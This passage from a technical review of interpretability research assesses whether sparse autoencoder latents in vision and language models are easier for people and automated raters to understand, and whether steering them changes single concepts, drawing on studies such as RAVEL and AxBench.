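On the ordinary test, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the two baselines leaves 23 and 26 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. Suppose people are always right when they recognise a feature and otherwise do only as well as the baseline. The share of trials on which they recognise it is then

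(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is about 57% for both networks. The control therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is more interpretable, but doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is.

The comparison of neurons with learned directions is more reliable because both come from the same network and the later experiments matched categories. But the 2024 study didn't check whether the baseline also differs between neurons and directions.

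### Pointing at features and describing them

The 2026 study replaced the forced choice with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an SAE latent, heatmaps showing where it was active, and an artificial image generated to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new image, while others described the latent in their own words.

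Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which people use for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text. For each of 559 images, the researchers selected the three latents that most affected a classifier's decision. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

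The score for a click depends on p, the share of the image with lower activation than the clicked point, and m, the share with below-average activation:

s = 0.5 p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point with higher activation than 90% of the image scores 0.90 when m is 0.5 and 0.75 when m is 0.8. A click on a point with average activation always scores 0.5, which the researchers call chance. But by the formula, random clicks average 0.35 when m is 0.8, so guessing scores lower on features that are active in only a small part of the image.

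The plausibility of a description is its similarity to the most active parts of the images, measured with a version of CLIP. Unrelated texts and images have an average similarity of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The table gives median scores for the first three measures, with click scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
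|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. Ranking models only by how well people say they understand their features could therefore give the wrong order.

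Recoding models as sparse latents doesn't make them all equally readable. This study can't show whether SAE latents are easier to understand than neurons, because it didn't include neurons. It also can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of its SAE, since the same kind of SAE may suit one model better than another, as the earlier work on SAE geometry suggests.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But they tested only six models, and with so few, even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.77 for classification and for dividing images into regions, so a trade-off is still possible, although the correlations were close to zero for a third task, grouping parts of an object.

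The best predictor of interpretability was how narrowly a latent's activity was focused within the image, which the researchers measured by applying the formula for H to the heatmaps. This focus had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It is concentration over areas of an image, which differs from concentration over dimensions because a latent can be the only one for its concept and still respond to whole scenes. A focused latent is probably easier to understand because it shows people which part of the image to look at.

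Models whose broad categories resembled people's tended to have more interpretable latents. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* tests this more directly by comparing DINOv2 with a version adjusted to match human similarity judgments. People found the adjusted version significantly more interpretable than the original and DINOv3. A feature's interpretability therefore depends partly on whether the model groups things as people do, which concentration alone doesn't guarantee.

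### Ratings of language-model features

Tests on text have relied more on ratings, often by small groups of specialists. Colin and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Bricken and colleagues compared 162 neurons and sparse features. A single author rated them all and found the sparse features much more interpretable than the neurons.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of dimensions and SAE latents from Pythia-70M on a scale of 0 to 100. For each one, the raters saw the words and passages that activated it most strongly, and the output words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it. The raters also wrote a description of each one.

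| How researchers chose the units | Original dimensions | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on choosing verb forms | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on classifying professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The latents that mattered most for a task were easier to interpret than random ones. This is encouraging because researchers trying to explain how a model does a task will look at those latents first. The original dimensions didn't show the same pattern.

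The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of SAEs. Marks and colleagues call the original dimensions neurons, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on each one. They trained their SAEs on layer outputs and the residual stream, which have no privileged basis. The activations inside MLP layers do have one, so neurons there might have scored higher.

The raters, who came from a Slack channel, were also machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the general public would probably give more varied ratings. They also noticed that raters often described a latent by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A rater can therefore give a latent a high rating but describe it wrongly, and the study didn't ask raters to make predictions that would reveal the mistake.

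In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues themselves inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts, and the latents seemed much clearer. Claude 3 Opus, the AI model in their larger comparison described earlier, also graded how well the text that activated each unit fitted the unit's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Latents again scored higher than neurons.

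Researchers examined four easily described latents and found that weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds when its concept is present. Raters who see only the strongest examples can't judge either property, so their ratings may be too high.

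### Automated substitutes for human raters

Language models now do most of this rating because they are cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used much the same procedure as the earlier tests on random networks. A language model explained each latent from 40 passages, then used the explanation to predict which of 100 other examples activate it. Explaining and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, or 9 cents each. But tests with people needn't cost much more. In 2026, Colin and colleagues paid participants about $1,300 in total to test roughly 6,000 latents, most of them only once or twice.

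Sparse codes have scored better on automated tests from the start. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early post about Pythia-70M, reports that sparse features scored higher than every alternative it tested. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related study of the same model found SAE latents less polysemantic than PCA directions, particularly in early layers. PCA also fits its axes to the data, so this result suggests that sparsity itself makes features easier to interpret, at least when a language model does the scoring.

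That evidence depends on how well automated judgments match human ones. For *C²R* (2026), three people did the same explaining and predicting as a language model, using 30 latents from Gemma-2-2B. The model agreed with 97.3% of their predictions, but the correlation between its scores for the latents and theirs was only 0.74. Both figures can be right if most scores are high, because a few disagreements then affect the correlation a lot. Each person also made only 15 predictions per latent. The sample contained no neurons, so it doesn't show whether the model and people would agree about units that are hard to describe.

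Other recent checks on text provide less independent evidence. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two of the paper's authors did the human evaluation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the ratings of two language models, which rated latents without knowing which SAE they came from. The models were fairly consistent with each other, but both could differ from people in the same way.

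*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes an automatic index of interpretability for vision networks and validates it against people's accuracy on the forced-choice test. An index that matches those results may also reproduce their flaws, including credit for answers people reached by elimination.

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the method used for text to vision SAEs. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model write a caption for every square. A language model then used the captions to explain a latent and predict how active it would be in each square of other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the captions carried useful information.

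Sixteen people also did the task. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water. The language model outscored the average person on both, by 0.66 to 0.51 for branches and 0.88 to 0.63 for water. An automated score may therefore overestimate how well people would understand a latent, even if it ranks latents correctly.

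The researchers then evaluated three SAE designs on three vision models and three datasets. They compared their own score with the Monosemanticity Score, an existing measure based on how similar a latent's activating images are. For each design, the table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The basic SAE uses an L1 penalty, and matching pursuit selects latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed.

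| SAE | Latents active | Automated explanation score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The sparsest design had the best explanations but the lowest Monosemanticity Score. The basic SAE beat the TopK SAE on both measures, although it had more than twice as many active latents. Sparsity alone therefore didn't predict which latents were easier to explain. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that some low scores may come from vague captions rather than unclear latents. Both latents in their human survey came from a matching-pursuit SAE, so the survey can't show which measure better matches how people would rank the designs.

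## Tests of whether changing one dimension changes one concept

A person can recognise what a dimension responds to without knowing what the model does with it. Suppose a layer stores the code (*a*, *a*, *b*) and the next layer reads only the first and third numbers. A probe predicts *a* perfectly from the second number, and a person would label that number correctly, but changing it doesn't affect the output.

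Trained networks store information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could predict a property well above chance even when it occurred at random and had no bearing on the network's task. The property was harder to predict from smaller representations, but the network did its task about equally well. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's representations and measured how its behaviour changed. A probe's accuracy on a property wasn't correlated with how much the task depended on that property.

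Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of their scale. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

### Steering a latent

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the output. With an SAE, researchers usually set one latent to a chosen value, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to

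h̃ = h + (α·mᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the latent's current activation, mᵢ is its highest activation in a set of texts, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and α sets the strength of the steering. For an inactive latent with a highest activation of 3, steering with α = 5 adds 15 times its decoder direction to the representation.

If each latent controls one concept, steering it should change that concept and leave the others alone. Most studies check only the intended concept.

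### Four concepts at once

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could make two values, such as "science" and "positive", occur together more often by repeating some kinds of sentence. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

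The latents were well disentangled by the usual scores, and even simple probes could recover all the concepts almost perfectly from the full code. Completeness was low, which fits with the sparse probes generally needing about 10 latents per concept. For the SAEs with an L1 penalty, the probes were still improving at 50 latents.

For each value of each concept, Mueller and colleagues then steered the latent most correlated with it, at five times its highest activation. A linear probe on the model's last layer gave every value a score, in log-odds, before and after. They summarised the changes in two ratios:

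selectivity = effect of a latent on its own concept / total effect of that latent on the other concepts

independence = effect on a concept of its own latent / total effect on that concept of the other concepts' latents

Both ratios ignore the signs of the effects. They also leave out other values of the same concept, because raising "past" has to lower "present". Suppose steering a latent for the past tense raises the score for "past" by 3 and changes the scores for the nine values of voice, sentiment and domain by 1 each. Its selectivity is 3/9, or 0.33. A latent that affected every value equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14.

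The table gives the range over both models and two levels of correlation in the training data (0.1 and 0.9). "Best" is the highest score for any one concept or latent. The TopK SAEs kept 128 latents per input. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from differences between paired sentences.

| SAE | Independence, average | Independence, best | Selectivity, average | Selectivity, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
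| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.23–0.32 | 0.40–0.62 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.36–0.52 |
| TopK | 0.43–0.76 | 0.55–1.25 | 0.45–0.84 | 0.60–1.01 |
| SSAE | 0.37–0.72 | 0.65–1.67 | 0.29–0.50 | 0.50–1.29 |

For every SAE, the unintended effects together were larger on average than the intended one, but they were spread over seven to nine values, so each was usually smaller than the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.25, a typical unintended effect is about half the size of the intended one, and at 0.84 it is about 15% of that size.

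Steering one latent changed its own concept and several others. Mueller and colleagues had expected steering a single latent to be too weak to change its concept, because the latents were specific but each concept had many of them.

Correlations in the training data don't explain the side effects. When the researchers raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons. Sparse codes had clear side effects too, as the TopK SAEs showed with only 0.6% to 2.4% of their latents active on any one input. The low scores of the ReLU SAEs are weak evidence about sparse codes, because 40% to 50% of their latents were active.

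Steering this strongly may have made the side effects worse, since ordinary text never pushes a latent to five times its maximum. The probe was accurate on ordinary sentences, but it may be less reliable on representations this unusual. The sentences also came from a simple grammar with only four concepts.

### Effects that add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether latents are disjoint, meaning that their effects don't interact. They steered two latents separately, added the two changes in a concept's score, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. The sums matched the changes from joint steering with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case.

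This is compatible with low selectivity, as the rotated code shows. It stores u = (a+b)/√2 and v = (a−b)/√2.

| Change | Effect on a | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| Raise u by √2 | +1 | +1 |
| Raise v by √2 | +1 | −1 |
| Raise both | +2 | 0 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, so u and v are perfectly disjoint. But neither is selective, because changing either one changes both concepts. Linear effects are enough for additivity, but selectivity also requires zero effect on other concepts.

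The additivity may be automatic for the SSAEs. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, which is also the probe's input, and a linear probe's score always responds additively to changes in its input. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, whose latents are in a middle layer, with several nonlinear layers between them and the probe. Even there, R² mostly reflects the largest effects, so it could miss interactions between weakly steered latents.

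A latent can respond to one concept and still change several because different weights determine the two. The encoder weights determine when it is active, while steering adds its decoder direction, and each later part of the model reads that direction in its own way. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes this with an approximation for small changes. If gⱼ is the direction to which a later latent j is most sensitive, adding α times dᵢ changes that latent by about

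α (gⱼ·dᵢ)

The side effects are therefore large when dᵢ overlaps with many such directions. Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent the effects were across texts and how many later latents changed. Properties that can be computed without steering, such as how crowded a latent's decoder direction is, partly predicted both measures, but the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, the latents that Duan predicted to be clean had more consistent and less disruptive effects on new text. In Llama 3.1 8B, their effects were less disruptive but not more consistent.

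### Changing one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids extreme values by copying activations from one prompt to another. Llama 2 7B normally completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". The test takes the part of the representation that supposedly holds the continent and replaces its value with the one from a sentence about Tokyo, which should change the answer to "Asia". When the model completes "People in Paris speak", the same replacement should leave the answer as "French".

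The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes, and the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. The tests cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes.

| What the researchers replace | How they choose it | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts |
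|---|---|---|---|
| The whole representation | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | Linear probe | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Original dimensions | Trained on replacements | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| A subspace (DAS) | Trained on replacements | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Original dimensions | Also trained to protect other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| A subspace (MDAS) | Also trained to protect other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

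Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by adjusting its directions until replacing the values along them changes the model's answer as intended. MDAS also trains the subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged. Both methods do better than selecting original dimensions with the same kind of training, so the attributes are more concentrated in directions than in single dimensions. The best MDAS subspaces took up about 4% of the space.

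Under the formula, an edit that does nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause score would be 0 and its Iso score would be 100%. The SAE latents scored slightly lower. But the comparison put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues didn't add back the reconstruction error, and leaving it out can damage other attributes. They also chose the latents with a probe, which selects latents that detect an attribute rather than latents that control it.

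No method, not even MDAS, could change a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without changing its longitude, although MDAS could separate language from continent. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests the cause lies in the model. Complete separation isn't always desirable. A model edited to place Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia, so a perfect Iso score for country would mean the model had become inconsistent.

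Later tests produced a similar ranking. On *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark with four tasks and five models, DAS was best at locating the variables a model uses, and SAE latents did no better than the original dimensions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to find a variable, so some variables may not fit into a linear subspace.

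### Latents that detect and latents that control

The latent that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents in two ways, both based on the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote most if it were fed directly into the model's output.

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that also appear on the list.
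- The output score measures how much steering the latent makes the model predict a word from the list. The researchers start from a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and strongly increase the latent. They take the highest-ranked word on the list and compare its probability, weighted by its rank, before and after.

One study scored 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, late layers had the reverse, and middle layers were low on both. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced fluent sentences about hair.

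Discarding latents with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed words per generated text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

Other work also finds that how well a latent detects a concept is a poor guide to what changing that latent will do. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes latents in models of artificial grammars that had clear meanings but did not have the expected effects when changed. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the coefficients used to select latents had the opposite sign to the measured steering effect for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the setting.

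However, choosing latents by their effect doesn't make them selective. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with the latents that had the largest estimated influence on the final probe. Steering these latents changed the intended concepts much more, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower than before. Searching for large effects doesn't exclude latents that also affect other concepts.

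### Comparisons with supervised directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler ways to find a direction. The 500 concepts it used came from the published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. DiffMean (difference of means) subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it in the model's output. *AxBench* also tested LoRA, which adjusts the model's weights slightly, and prompting, which tells the model to include the concept.

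The detection score is an AUC, like the earlier scores for sparse probes. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
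| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, by published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, by labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent that best separated the training examples greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE.

The earlier code (a+b, b) shows how a probe can fail in this way. The probe's direction for a is (1, −1) because it has to subtract b to read a cleanly. Adding this direction raises a by 2 but also lowers b by 1. DiffMean finds the direction (1, 0), which changes a alone. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the related point that an SAE's encoder detects features, but its decoder directions represent them better.

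Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published labels are often shallow, which partly explains the SAEs' poor performance. Selecting better features closes some of the gap. The next table shows steering scores on Gemma 2 9B, including those from a later test by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
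| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but much of it appeared before they filtered any latents. They suggest that different test instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the gain without filtering. Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 over their own unfiltered results. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose latent scored too low, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts.

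Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched latents of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still not as well as prompting. They also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made little difference. So latents chosen because they detected a topic could also control it, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that latents rarely do both. One possible reason is that Arad and colleagues' input score is based on specific words, while a tag describes the topic of a whole post. Another is that keeping only the best matches favours concepts that the SAE represents well.

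The supervised methods have also improved. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the same 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. When labelled examples of a known concept are available, training a direction or a small adapter is still the better choice.

The benchmark's steering scores show which methods control a concept, but none of them directly measures changes in other concepts. A method can score well by producing fluent, relevant text about the right topic, even if it also changes the text's tense or sentiment.

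### Where sparse codes do better

One advantage of sparse codes is that a few latents can account for much of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M, from the third layer onward, that make verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 of the original dimensions. Removing a few of these latents and error terms eliminated the behaviour, while hundreds of the original dimensions had to be removed for the same effect.

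Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because one error term can contain information from many dimensions. As in their human ratings, they also used layer outputs as the original dimensions, and neurons inside the MLP layers would probably have been a stronger baseline.

Sparse codes can also be a better starting point for steering with several latents. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's scoring to test control over six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Optimising sparse features gave the best score on five of the six, though sometimes by a small margin over optimising the original activations (1.399 compared with 1.389 for "evaluate"). An SAE can split a concept among several related latents, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)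 suggests that including these can work better than choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores.

Latents have the clearest advantage over supervised methods when labels can't separate two concepts. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A supervised method can't learn from these biographies which direction represents gender and which represents profession. They instead found the latents that most influenced the classifier, and a person read descriptions of these latents and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on data in which gender and profession were unrelated.

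| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing original dimensions | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| After removing latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing latents and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy for gender measures how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The groups are male and female professors and nurses. After retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

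With this method, the person can remove as many gender latents as they find, so low completeness matters less than it does when steering a single latent. Each latent must still be specific enough that removing it keeps the information about the profession. The final accuracy suggests that most of the removed latents were this specific, at least for this pair of concepts in a small model.
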